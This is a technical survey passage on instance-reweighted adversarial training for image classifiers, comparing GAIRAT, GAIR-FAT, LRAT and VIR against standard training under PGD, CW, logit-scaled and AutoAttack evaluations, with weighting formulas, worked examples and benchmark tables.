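GAIR-FAT combines the weights with early stopping. It runs early-stopped PGD with the same counter and puts the friendly example into the weighted loss.

Stopping the attack just past the boundary lowers a fragile image's loss and therefore its influence, while weighting raises its influence. Guarded images get the full attack in both FAT and standard training, so only the weight changes their influence. The table shows these effects for the batch of 28 attackable and 100 guarded images, assuming the friendly example has a probability of 0.475 for the correct class. Influence here is the weight times the size of the loss gradient on the correct logit.

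| Method | One attackable image | One guarded image | Attackable images' share of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.95 | 0.20 | 57% |
| FAT | 0.52 | 0.20 | 42% |
| GAIRAT | 4.3 | 0.00004 | over 99.9% |
| GAIR-FAT | 2.4 | 0.00004 | over 99.9% |

When the two methods are combined, the weights have much more effect than early stopping, because the weights differ by a factor of more than 20,000 and early stopping changes an image's influence by less than half. Fragile images therefore still dominate every update, but each one requires only a small movement of the boundary.

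That description fits small values of τ, but in the main experiment τ rose from 0 to 3 at epoch 40 and to 6 at epoch 70, while the weights took effect after epoch 60. With τ = 6, an image with κ = 3 gets nine of its ten steps, and any image with κ of 4 or more gets all ten. GAIR-FAT was therefore almost the same as GAIRAT for most of the weighted phase. Its clean accuracy was 2.8 points higher than GAIRAT's at the best checkpoint, probably because its attacks were weaker early in training.

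GAIR-FAT had 0.6 points lower clean accuracy than FAT, but 5.0 points higher accuracy under PGD-20 and 7.4 points higher under PGD+. Because it also beat standard training on all three measures, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues conjecture that robustness and accuracy need not conflict, but this depends on using PGD to measure robustness.

In a ResNet-18 run of the combination where τ stayed small throughout, the weights neither helped nor harmed. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to FAT's slower gain in robustness at small τ, which leaves fewer guarded images to overwhelm the rest. The weights may also need nearly full attacks to have an effect, since friendly examples just past the boundary all have about the same modest loss.

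### Support vector machines, boosting and focal loss

The idea that examples near the boundary matter most is older than deep learning. Cortes and Vapnik observed in the 1990s that the separating plane with the largest margin depends on only a small part of the training data, which they called the support vectors. The optimisation determines which points these are, so nobody has to choose a weight function.

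GAIRAT chooses which images to emphasize, but nothing guarantees that the network will stay robust on the rest. If the network stops training on its guarded images, which take many steps to attack, it may forget them. The attack would then need fewer steps to fool it on those images, and their weights would rise again. This feedback is the main safeguard against forgetting, and it depends on how well the step count measures an image's vulnerability.

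Boosting also gives more weight to hard examples. AdaBoost, introduced in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996), trains a series of simple classifiers. After each round it multiplies the example weights by factors that make the next classifier concentrate on the examples the previous one got wrong. The final prediction is a weighted vote of all the classifiers, including the early ones that handle the easy examples. GAIRAT trains a single network, which must learn the hard images without getting worse on the easy ones, and it calculates new weights for every batch instead of updating earlier ones.

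Focal loss, which Lin, Goyal and colleagues introduced in 2017 for detecting objects in images, is closest to GAIRAT in form. It multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class and γ is usually 2. For the attackable and guarded images in the batch above, with p at 0.05 and 0.8, the factors are 0.90 and 0.04, a ratio of about 23, compared with more than 20,000 for GAIRAT's weights. Focal loss measures difficulty from the model's output, and the blocking effect implies that this measure is unreliable in adversarial training.

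More recent work has nevertheless returned to weighting images by the model's outputs. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) weights each image by the inverse of the absolute gap between its correct logit and the largest wrong one, and runs PGD only on selected images to save computation. Because the formula uses the absolute gap, an image that the model misclassifies with great confidence gets a small weight, whereas GAIRAT would give it the largest.

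## How GAIRAT fared under stronger attacks

GAIRAT's lead over standard adversarial training was measured with PGD attacks on the cross-entropy loss, the same kind of attack it trains on. Running those attacks for more steps barely reduced the lead, but changing the attack's loss while keeping the same 8/255 budget reversed the ranking. In re-runs on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT scored 8 points below standard adversarial training under AutoAttack on a wide network and nearly 12 points below it on ResNet-18.

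### Multiplying the logits by ten

Hitaj and colleagues changed PGD only by multiplying all the logits by a constant before computing the cross-entropy. This changes the gradient that the attack follows but none of the model's decisions. The perturbed images stay within the usual budget and the original model misclassifies them, so they are genuine adversarial examples.

The table shows what happened with a constant of ten. The middle column holds the published last-checkpoint accuracies on WRN-32-10, in per cent.

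| Method | PGD-20, logits unscaled | Effect of multiplying the logits by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.73 | attack becomes weaker |
| FAT | 46.79 | attack becomes weaker |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | accuracy falls to 43.89 |

A fair comparison uses the lowest figure for each model. On that basis, GAIRAT is 2.8 points behind standard training, whereas the published figures put it 7 points ahead. The two GAIRAT figures were measured with different groups' attack code, which could explain a small part of the ten-point drop but is unlikely to explain most of it.

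Hitaj and colleagues also tried constants from 0.01 to 100. A tester can use the lowest accuracy that any of these constants produces, because each one gives a legitimate attack. Trying only one constant is risky because the best value depends on the size of the model's logits.

### How the scale of the logits steers the attack

The formula for the cross-entropy gradient suggests why the constant matters. For an image x with correct class y, it is

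$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{j\ne y}p_j\,\big(\nabla_x z_j-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

where z is a logit and p a probability. Each term points in the direction that raises one wrong logit relative to the correct one. On CIFAR-10 there are nine wrong classes, and PGD follows a blend of nine directions, each counted in proportion to its class's probability. To fool the model, though, only one wrong logit has to overtake the correct one. The runner-up usually has the least distance to cover.

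Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1.0, the runner-up has 0.8 and the other eight classes have 0. The runner-up's share of the blend is then e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + 8), or about 22%, and the other 78% goes to eight classes that are far behind. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the runner-up's share to e^8 / (e^8 + 8), or about 99.7%. The table repeats this calculation for constants across the range that Hitaj and colleagues tried.

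| Constant | Runner-up's share of the blend | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.2% | 0.101 |
| 0.1 | 11.9% | 0.108 |
| 1 | 21.8% | 0.210 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.881 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 1, after rounding |

At the smallest constants, the nine wrong classes count almost equally, so the attack has hardly any information about which one is close. At a constant of 100, the correct class's probability is within about two billionths of 1. Single-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, so the gradient on the correct logit becomes zero. The useful constants for this image lie in between.

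Blending also means that the image with the highest loss may not be misclassified. In the example above, raising the eight trailing logits from 0 to 0.5 leaves the prediction correct but increases the loss from 1.56 to 1.90. Raising the runner-up from 0.8 to 1.05 flips the prediction but increases the loss only to 1.61. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore select the first change, even though it doesn't cause an error. If the logits are multiplied by ten, the losses become 0.17 for the first change and 0.97 for the second, so the attack would select the one that flips the prediction.

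A model with larger logits doesn't have this problem. If the correct logit is 5, the runner-up's 4 and the rest 0, the runner-up already has 87% of the blend. Multiplying by ten then helps the attack little and brings the correct class's probability closer to rounding to one. It does round to one for an image whose top two logits are 2 apart, because the gap becomes 20. Multiplying by ten can also keep the attack aimed at the runner-up when another class would be easier to reach. Either effect could explain why it weakened the attack on standard training and FAT.

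This explanation is an inference from the formula, and it depends on GAIRAT producing smaller gaps between logits than the other methods. That is plausible because GAIRAT gives almost no weight to guarded images, where further training would widen the gaps. It trains mainly on images that the model gets wrong under attack, where spreading the probability over several classes is an easy way to lower the cross-entropy. A histogram of the gaps for each kind of model would test this.

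Hitaj and colleagues' own explanation is gradient masking. They say that rescaling the loss biases the model towards certain samples, which leaves it open to attacks that scale the logits. The blending argument is compatible with this, as it describes one way a gradient can mislead an attack without being zero.

In a later paper, *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Jain and Dutta describe the scaling in this experiment backwards. They write that methods like GAIRAT can enlarge the logits and that scaling them down produces strong attacks, citing Hitaj and colleagues. But the attack that broke GAIRAT multiplied its logits by ten. If the logits had been so large that probabilities rounded to zero or one, this would have made the rounding worse and the attack weaker.

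Jain and Dutta's own experiments include a case where the numbers are too large. They scaled the values entering the softmax in each attention block of an adversarially trained vision transformer. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD-100 was 61.10% without scaling, 59.43% with a factor of 0.01 and 66.78% with a factor of ten. A factor of ten therefore weakened the attack on the transformer, as it did on standard training and FAT, but strengthened the attack on GAIRAT.

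### Results under CW and AutoAttack

The CW attack offers a check on the blending argument, because its loss puts the full weight on the runner-up without any rescaling. Wang, Liu and colleagues ran it along with PGD-100, AutoAttack and APGD on the cross-entropy loss, and averaged five runs per method. Their figures on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent, were these:

| Network | Method | Clean | PGD-100 | APGD | CW | AutoAttack |
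|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-32-10 | Standard | 87.80 | 49.43 | 49.12 | 53.38 | 48.46 |
| WRN-32-10 | GAIRAT | 86.30 | 58.74 | 55.64 | 45.57 | 40.30 |
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 84.86 | 48.91 | 47.70 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
| ResNet-18 | GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 50.95 | 39.86 | 33.35 |

The re-run reproduced GAIRAT's advantage under PGD. GAIRAT scored 58.74% on the wide network, slightly above the 57.81% in the original paper, so poor training does not explain its low scores under other attacks. Under APGD, which uses the same loss as PGD, its lead shrank by about a third on the wide network and by nearly half on ResNet-18. Under CW, GAIRAT was 7.8 points behind standard training on the wide network and 11.8 behind on ResNet-18. All standard deviations are below one point.

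CW is a weaker attack than PGD on the standard models, which keep about 4 points more accuracy under CW on the wide network and 3 points more on ResNet-18. On GAIRAT, CW is far stronger than PGD. Multiplying the logits showed the same pattern, which fits the idea that PGD targets the wrong classes when attacking GAIRAT. AutoAttack lowered GAIRAT's accuracy by another 5 to 7 points. Part of this drop may come from its attacks that target one incorrect class at a time, as it did for MMA.

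Gradient masking explains why PGD overstated GAIRAT's robustness, but not why the model is less robust than one trained with equal weights. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute that to the step count, which depends on the path the attack takes. They illustrate this dependence with one image. PGD had almost stopped making progress on it by step 14 and still had not fooled the model after 50 steps, while a version of PGD with momentum and a searched step size fooled the model at step 15. The image would count as safe under the first attack and fragile under the second, though one image is little evidence of how often this happens.

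The same weights reduced AutoAttack accuracy less when used with other losses. The table compares the AutoAttack accuracy of ResNet-18 models trained on each of three losses, with and without weights based on the step count.

| Loss | Equal weights | Step-count weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.90 | 36.32 |
| TRADES | 48.10 | 44.40 |
| MART | 48.40 | 46.00 |

The 36.32% for GAIRAT here comes from a different comparison in the same paper, and the three-point difference from 33.35% shows that the recipe affects the result. Both figures are far below 44.90%. Adding the weights to TRADES lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 3.7 points and clean accuracy by 5.5 points, and adding them to MART lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 2.4 points. PGD-100 accuracy did not improve for either. GAIR-TRADES applies the weights to the clean loss, so the consistency penalty still treats every image equally, which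 may be why it lost less accuracy than GAIRAT did.

### The reply that PGD training cannot stop every attack

In the conclusion of *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that GAIRAT defends well against PGD but less well against some other attacks. They argue that it is unreasonable to expect a defence trained on one attack to stop all of them. As future work, they suggest training on all known attacks with a manageable amount of computation.

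If training on PGD caused the problem, other methods that train on PGD would have it too. The table uses figures from Wang, Liu and colleagues to show how many points each method lost when the test changed from PGD-100 to AutoAttack.

| Method | Loss on WRN-32-10 | Loss on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| FAT | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| TRADES | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| GAIRAT | 18.4 | 21.5 |

Standard adversarial training and GAIRAT use the same attack on the same images and differ only in the weights, so the weights cause most of GAIRAT's drop in accuracy under stronger attacks. FAT and TRADES change the attack in other ways and also keep nearly all of their PGD accuracy.

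The reply also fits badly with Hitaj and colleagues' attack, which is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with one number changed. Both this scaled PGD and AutoAttack stay inside the region that GAIRAT trained on, so the reply does not excuse its failures against them. It would fit a test that used rotations or large changes to a few pixels, which a model trained for changes of up to 8 levels per colour value would not necessarily resist.

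### The model with extra data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also published a GAIRAT model in their code repository that did well under AutoAttack, with 59.64% accuracy, and had 89.36% clean accuracy. They trained it on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 500,000 images from a larger collection with pseudo-labels, which are labels assigned by a model. This result does not contradict Hitaj and colleagues' figure of 43.89%, because they tested models trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

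Carmon and colleagues prepared the extra images for their own method in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which does not give images more weight for being close to the decision boundary. Their model has the same architecture, WRN-28-10, and reaches 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% under AutoAttack. The two models are adjacent on RobustBench, where GAIRAT leads by 0.11 points under AutoAttack, or 11 of the 10,000 test images.

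Even that lead depends on a difference in attack budgets. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues evaluated their model at 0.031, the budget they trained with, while the other model faced 8/255, which is about 0.0314. The gap is about a tenth of a level (1/255). Ding and colleagues' standard model lost about 5 points for each extra level between 4 and 8, so the gap would account for roughly half a point. At equal budgets GAIRAT would probably be slightly behind.

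Each method has only one model here, so a difference of half a point means little. The comparison does show that the high score comes from the extra data rather than the weights, and that the weights can be nearly harmless in some recipes. Carmon and colleagues' training loss has the same kind of consistency penalty as TRADES, and the step-count weights did less damage with TRADES than with standard training.

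According to its repository, the model is the best publicly available WRN-28-10 in both accuracy and robustness. But the repository's own table lists a public model by Wu and colleagues with 60.04% accuracy under AutoAttack and 1.1 points lower clean accuracy.

### Standings on RobustBench

As of April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 lists 98 models trained for robustness, and GAIRAT's model with extra data ranks 35th. The top model is a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. All ten of the top models either trained on at least 20 million synthetic images or build on a network that did. The best model with GAIRAT's architecture, WRN-28-10, has 67.73% robust accuracy and was trained with 20 million synthetic images.

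The table lists entries for methods that this subject keeps returning to, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent.

| Rank | Model | Network | Additional images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | DyART | WRN-28-10 | 10 million synthetic | 93.69 | 63.89 |
| 35 | GAIRAT | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 | 89.36 | 59.64 |
| 36 | Carmon and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 | 89.69 | 59.53 |
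| 64 | FAT | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.52 | 53.51 |
| 65 | Rice and colleagues | WRN-34-20 | none | 85.34 | 53.42 |
| 67 | TRADES | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| 79 | Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | none | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 84 | MMA | WRN-28-4 | none | 84.36 | 41.44 |

The ranked models use different networks and datasets, so the ranking is weak evidence of which training method is better. FAT's entry is probably the TRADES version with the larger training budget, since their clean accuracies are close. If so, early stopping raised TRADES's accuracy under AutoAttack by about 0.4 points on the same architecture and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.4 points. DyART ranks highest among the methods that work directly on margins, but it had twenty times as many additional images as GAIRAT's model.

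Croce and colleagues built a warning into AutoAttack for models on which its result may be unreliable. For most models on the leaderboard, no attack has produced a lower accuracy than AutoAttack. One exception is a model based on neural differential equations. AutoAttack gave 71.28%, and adversarial examples made against the network it was built from lowered this to 64.20%. For GAIRAT's model trained with extra data, AutoAttack's 59.64% is still the lowest accuracy on the leaderboard.

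### Short attacks and long ones

Testers keep using weak attacks because strong ones take much more computation. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading weak attacks can be on 42 pretrained vision networks. They kept each network fixed, trained a linear classifier on its outputs, and attacked it with PGD at a small budget, first for 10 steps and then for 200, with five restarts for each step size. The longer attack took 41 hours of GPU time, and the shorter one took 2.

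Accuracy under the 10-step attack did not predict how many points a network would lose by 200 steps (rank correlation −0.006). Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct predictions after 10 steps and 8.4% after 200, while another, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only 2.0 points.

A different number from the same short test was much more informative. Huang and colleagues measured how much further a ten-step attack reduced the gap between the correct logit and the runner-up than a single step did. They divided this by the reduction that a linear approximation predicts for the whole budget, and called the result drift. A large drift means that the attack kept reducing the gap after its first step and could probably reduce it further. The rank correlation between drift and the networks' later losses was 0.811. Long tests on the 11 networks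 with the largest drift found 11 of the 17 fragile ones, while long tests on 11 networks chosen by accuracy under the short attack found 5.

The study didn't include adversarial training as a baseline for any of the 42 networks, so the size of the collapses isn't evidence about GAIRAT. GAIRAT would also have passed such a test if the attack had followed cross-entropy, since its accuracy under PGD had settled between 10 and 100 steps. Its weakness appeared only when the loss changed. Drift is a ratio of two changes in the logit gap, so multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't affect it, which removes one of the two ways a test can mislead.

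GAIRAT gives the same tiny weight to every image that survives its ten-step attack. On another transformer, Huang and colleagues compared images whose margins looked similar after ten steps but whose drift differed. They found that 91.7% of the low-drift images survived 200 steps, compared with only 33.3% of the high-drift images. The gap is probably smaller in an adversarially trained network, because adversarial training tends to smooth the loss around each image. But a weight based only on surviving ten steps would treat both groups as equally safe.

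## LRAT and VIR: weights meant to survive stronger attacks

Locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT) and vulnerability-aware instance reweighting (VIR) are meant to keep GAIRAT's advantage under PGD without its collapse under other attacks. LRAT trains on examples from two attacks and weights each example by how badly that attack hurts the model. VIR combines two measures of fragility and sets a minimum weight so that no image drops out of training. Both methods avoid the collapse, but under AutoAttack, LRAT and VIR with the standard loss score about the same as standard adversarial training. VIR gains 1.5 to 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 when applied to TRADES, but much of that gain probably comes from a stronger penalty.

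### Safe from one attack, exposed to another

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, found that about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images had a weight below 0.2 in a GAIRAT model. GAIRAT gives these images little weight because they resist PGD. Gao and colleagues object that an image that resists PGD may still be misclassified under the CW attack, and a model that has stopped learning from that image has no defence against this.

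As evidence, they ranked all 50,000 training images by vulnerability under PGD and again under CW, and compared the 10,000 most vulnerable in each ranking. The two groups differed substantially, both in a standard adversarially trained model and in a GAIRAT model.

Part of this disagreement comes from how vulnerability was measured. The PGD measure was the probability of the correct class on the attacked image, and the CW measure was that probability minus the highest probability of any wrong class. The PGD measure, like cross-entropy, can rank an image the model classifies correctly as more vulnerable than one it gets wrong, which the CW measure never does. The two rankings could therefore differ even if both attacks produced identical images.

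A later count suggests a smaller difference between the attacks. In *Adaptive Weight Assignment for Adversarial Training Based on Predicted Class Probabilities*, Atsague, Tian and Fakorede (2025) attacked a TRADES model with budgets that rose in four steps from 0.031 to 0.071. The number of correctly classified deer fell by 76, 52, 35 and 19 under PGD-20, a total of 182, and by 80, 40, 22 and 26 under CW, a total of 168. These counts don't show whether the two attacks fooled the model on the same deer.

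Gao and colleagues also trained GAIRAT on CW examples instead of PGD examples, and its accuracy under CW still dropped below that of standard training. This is further evidence against the reply that GAIRAT fails only because no defence trained on PGD can stop every attack, since this model was trained on the same attack used to test it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the step-count formula works only for PGD. The result also weakens their account, unless the weights in this run still came from counting PGD steps, as the formula's definition suggests.

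### Pairing each image with its adversarial versions

LRAT attacks every image with m different attacks and trains on all the results. For image xᵢ, let x̃ᵢⱼ be the version that attack j produces and ωᵢⱼ its weight. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\Big[C-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\omega_{ij}\Big]_+ L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\omega_{ij}\,L(\theta,\tilde{x}_{ij},y_i)\Big)$$

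where the bracket with the plus sign means "this value, or zero if it is negative". The second sum is the weighted loss on the attacked versions. If their weights add up to less than the constant C, the first term gives the missing weight to the clean image, so every image keeps a total weight of at least C.

In the experiments m is 2, and the attacks are PGD and CW with ten steps each. The weights come from the two vulnerability measures V:

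$$V^{\mathrm{PGD}}=p_y(\tilde{x}),\qquad V^{\mathrm{CW}}=p_y(\tilde{x})-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(\tilde{x}),\qquad \omega=\alpha\,(1-V)^{\beta}$$

with α = 2, β = 0.5 and C = 0.1. A lower V means a more vulnerable image and gives a larger weight.

Gao and colleagues call this weighting local because it is meant to compare the PGD and CW versions of the same image rather than different images. If the model withstands PGD but not CW on an image, that image contributes mainly through its CW version and is never left out entirely.

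The published settings don't quite give every image the same total weight. An image's total weight is whichever is larger, C or the sum of its ω values. Totals would be equal only if C exceeded every sum, but the sums can reach 4.8, and Gao and colleagues tried values of C from 0.1 to 0.6. Fragile images therefore still count for more than safe ones, though by much less than in GAIRAT.

The batch of 28 attackable and 100 guarded images from the GAIRAT example shows how much. Suppose that both attacks leave the correct class with a probability of 0.05 on each attackable image and 0.8 on each guarded one, and the strongest wrong class with 0.60 and 0.10. The weights are then:

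| Image | PGD version | CW version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable | 1.95 | 2.49 | 4.44 |
| Guarded | 0.89 | 1.10 | 1.99 |

Each attackable image has 2.2 times the weight of a guarded one. The guarded images keep 62% of the weight in the batch, compared with less than 0.02% under GAIRAT.

The floor hardly matters at these settings, because the two weights sum to less than 0.1 only when the model gives the correct class a probability of about 99.9% under both attacks, which is rare in an adversarially trained network.

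### LRAT under CW and AutoAttack

The table compares LRAT with standard adversarial training at a budget of 8/255, in per cent. The SVHN models are ResNet-18 networks.

| Data and network | Method | Clean | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Standard | 82.88 | 51.16 | 49.74 | 48.57 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | LRAT | 82.80 | 53.01 | 50.49 | 48.60 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | Standard | 83.42 | 53.13 | 52.26 | 46.21 |
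| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | LRAT | 83.02 | 55.01 | 53.72 | 46.13 |
| SVHN | Standard | 92.38 | 55.97 | 52.90 | 47.84 |
| SVHN | LRAT | 92.30 | 59.76 | 55.47 | 47.65 |

LRAT gains 1.9 to 3.8 points under PGD and 0.8 to 2.6 under CW, with little loss of clean accuracy. It trains on both of those attacks, so only AutoAttack tests the claim here that it holds up against attacks it has not seen. Under AutoAttack the differences are +0.03, −0.08 and −0.19, so LRAT loses almost nothing, whereas GAIRAT fell 16 points behind standard training on ResNet-18. A version of LRAT built on TRADES gained at most 0.09 points over plain TRADES under AutoAttack, across two networks and two checkpoints.

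The wide-network AutoAttack figures may be unreliable. The standard model is 2.5 points better than ResNet-18 under CW but 2.4 points worse under AutoAttack, although wide networks usually do better on both. In the same comparison, GAIRAT has the same median and standard deviation under CW and AutoAttack, which looks like a copying error.

Gao and colleagues say the improvement under AutoAttack is minor because AutoAttack is not among the training attacks, which fits their main claim. They recommend training on several attacks that differ in what they search for, but warn that including weak attacks lowers robustness.

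They also tested the parts of the method separately on ResNet-18. Training on weighted PGD examples alone gave 47.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, weighted CW examples alone gave 47.81%, and both together gave 47.80%, all slightly below the 48.57% from unweighted PGD training. Adding the floor to the combination raised accuracy to 48.60%, or 48.90% when the floor used the PGD version instead of the clean image. Since the floor should rarely apply at C = 0.1, some of this difference may be variation between training runs.

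No experiment used both attacks with equal weights in training, so LRAT's gain under CW could come entirely from adding CW examples. The second attack roughly doubles the computation before each parameter update, from ten backward passes per image to twenty, and the update itself has to process more versions of each image. Gao and colleagues do not report training times.

### The VIR weight, term by term

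Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, motivate their weighting with differences between classes. They cite an earlier result in which an ordinarily trained network classified 89% of cats and 96% of ships correctly, but after adversarial training the accuracies under PGD were about 17% and 59%. They want to give more weight to images like the cats, which resemble another class even before an attack.

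For a clean image x with label y and its PGD version x′, the weight is

$$w=\alpha\,e^{-\gamma\,p_y(x)}\cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)+\beta$$

The exponential measures vulnerability before the attack. It is largest when the model gives the correct class a low probability on the clean image, and γ sets how fast it falls as that probability rises. The KL divergence measures how much the attack changes the prediction. TRADES minimises this divergence, but VIR uses it only as a multiplier and does not train on its gradient. The constant α scales the product, and β is the minimum weight. With the standard loss, α is 7, γ is 10 and β is 0.007.

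The table works through three images. The eight remaining classes share the leftover probability equally.

| Clean image | Correct class, clean → attacked | Main rival, clean → attacked | First factor | KL | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | 0.95 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.18 | 0.0005 | 0.110 | 0.0071 |
| Correct, uncertain | 0.50 → 0.20 | 0.30 → 0.60 | 0.047 | 0.250 | 0.019 |
| Misclassified | 0.10 → 0.02 | 0.70 → 0.88 | 2.58 | 0.139 | 0.366 |

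The uncertain image gets 2.7 times the weight of the confident one, and the misclassified image gets 52 times the weight of the confident one. The attack changes the prediction most on the uncertain image, but the exponential affects the weight more, so the largest weights go to images that the model gets wrong even without an attack.

Both factors seem necessary. On ResNet-18, weighting by the exponential alone raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 51.58% to 54.50% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 47.92% to 45.48%. GAIRAT fails in the same way, but more severely. Weighting by the KL term alone had almost no effect. The product of the two gave 47.32% under AutoAttack without the floor of 0.007 and 48.21% with it. Fakorede and colleagues suspect that earlier weights did badly under strong attacks because they nearly removed the less vulnerable images from training, and the lower accuracy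 without the floor fits that explanation.

### Existing weights under six tests

Fakorede and colleagues compared VIR with GAIRAT and with MAIL, the method by Wang, Liu and colleagues that weights images by the gap between class probabilities. An image gets more weight the less the probability of its correct class exceeds the highest wrong one. They used two attacks that don't need the model's gradients. Square Attack is the random search from AutoAttack, and SPSA estimates a gradient from the model's outputs on many slightly altered copies of the image. The figures are percentages, averaged over four runs on CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10 at a budget of 0.031.

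| Method | Clean | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack | Square | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.17 | 54.45 | 55.17 | 51.90 | 60.12 | 61.05 |
| GAIRAT | 85.24 | 57.09 | 44.96 | 42.29 | 51.97 | 52.15 |
| MAIL | 84.83 | 58.86 | 51.26 | 47.10 | 58.34 | 59.24 |
| VIR, standard loss | 87.13 | 59.82 | 56.11 | 51.94 | 60.51 | 62.59 |
| TRADES | 85.20 | 54.81 | 56.02 | 53.09 | 59.18 | 61.15 |
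| VIR, TRADES loss | 84.95 | 57.56 | 56.92 | 54.55 | 59.73 | 61.45 |

GAIRAT and MAIL are more accurate than standard training under PGD-100 but less accurate under the other four attacks. Square lowers GAIRAT's accuracy 5.1 points more than PGD-100 does, but lowers standard training's accuracy 5.7 points less. Fakorede and colleagues take GAIRAT's result as a possible sign of gradient masking.

VIR with the standard loss has the highest PGD-100 accuracy in the table, but PGD overstates its robustness too. Its accuracy drops 7.9 points from PGD-100 to AutoAttack, compared with 2.6 for standard training, and is only 0.7 points higher under Square than under PGD-100. Its lead over standard training shrinks from 5.4 points under PGD-100 to 0.04 under AutoAttack.

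Margin Decomposition, a second ensemble of attacks, gave results within about 0.4 points of AutoAttack's for every method on this network, so the ranking of methods under AutoAttack is unlikely to be specific to that ensemble.

### VIR against its own unweighted base

The table shows how many percentage points VIR gains over the same loss without the weights, which is a fair measure of their effect.

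| Data and network | Standard loss, PGD | Standard loss, AutoAttack | TRADES loss, PGD | TRADES loss, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +4.84 | +0.29 | +2.79 | +2.71 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | +5.37 | +0.04 | +2.75 | +1.46 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | +3.49 | −0.02 | +1.86 | +1.42 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | +6.78 | −0.03 | +3.39 | +4.42 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | +2.69 | +0.36 | +2.93 | +1.87 |
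| CIFAR-10 with 20 million synthetic images, WRN-28-10 | +1.75 | +0.53 | +1.49 | +1.28 |

With the standard loss, the gain under AutoAttack is at most about half a point, and in most rows it is within the variation between runs. VIR raises clean accuracy in five of the six rows, by up to 1.1 points, and lowers it by 1.3 points on SVHN.

The gains with TRADES are larger and mostly remain when the attack changes. But VIR also strengthens the penalty in TRADES. The baseline multiplies its consistency penalty by 4 on ResNet-18 and 6 on WRN-34-10. VIR multiplies it by 5 and then by the weight, which uses α = 8, γ = 3 and β = 1.6 for this loss. For the three images above, the weights are 1.65, 2.05 and 2.43, so the penalty is multiplied by 8.3 to 12.1. The weights differ by less than a factor of 1.5, but they all make the penalty much stronger than the baseline's.

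Fakorede and colleagues' own tests of VIR's settings suggest how much this matters. With α reduced from 8 to 1, the weights of the three images would lie between 1.61 and 1.70, which is almost uniform. ResNet-18 still reached 50.08% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.32% for TRADES and 51.03% for the full method. About two thirds of the gain therefore remains when the weights barely distinguish between images. A stronger penalty normally lowers clean accuracy, and VIR's clean accuracy was below that of TRADES in five of the six settings. A run of plain TRADES with a multiplier of about 8 after burn-in would show how much the weights add.

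VIR's effect on the weakest classes is harder to judge. It gives cats the largest total weight, and accuracy on the harder classes improved under PGD-100. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023) likewise found that weighting methods raise robust accuracy on weak classes. Its own method beat MAIL by more than 3 points under PGD, mostly on those classes. Both results were measured with PGD, which makes weighting methods look more robust than they are.

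### Settings, burn-in and checkpoints

LRAT compared every method at the checkpoint from epoch 60 of 100, when the learning rate first dropped. This is fair to the extent that all methods peak there, but GAIRAT peaked around epoch 90 of 120 in its original experiments on a wide network. Gao and colleagues do not give a burn-in length. They chose α, β and C by accuracy under PGD, which is used in training and is also the test on which weighting looks best. They found little variation between settings, so selecting by PGD accuracy probably did not change the results much. The standard deviations come from repeating the tests with five random seeds, and may not include differences between training runs.

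VIR's weighting started at epoch 76 of 115, just after the first drop in the learning rate. Fakorede and colleagues do not give a burn-in length for GAIRAT and MAIL, or say which checkpoint they tested. They probably tested an early one, because their standard model reached 54.45% under PGD-100, well above the 46% to 47% that comparable models had at the end of training in the GAIRAT paper. They ran GAIRAT at λ = −1, which discards more images than the λ = 0 used in GAIRAT's main experiments on wide networks. They also left out the version of MAIL that uses the TRADES loss, the natural comparison for VIR with TRADES.

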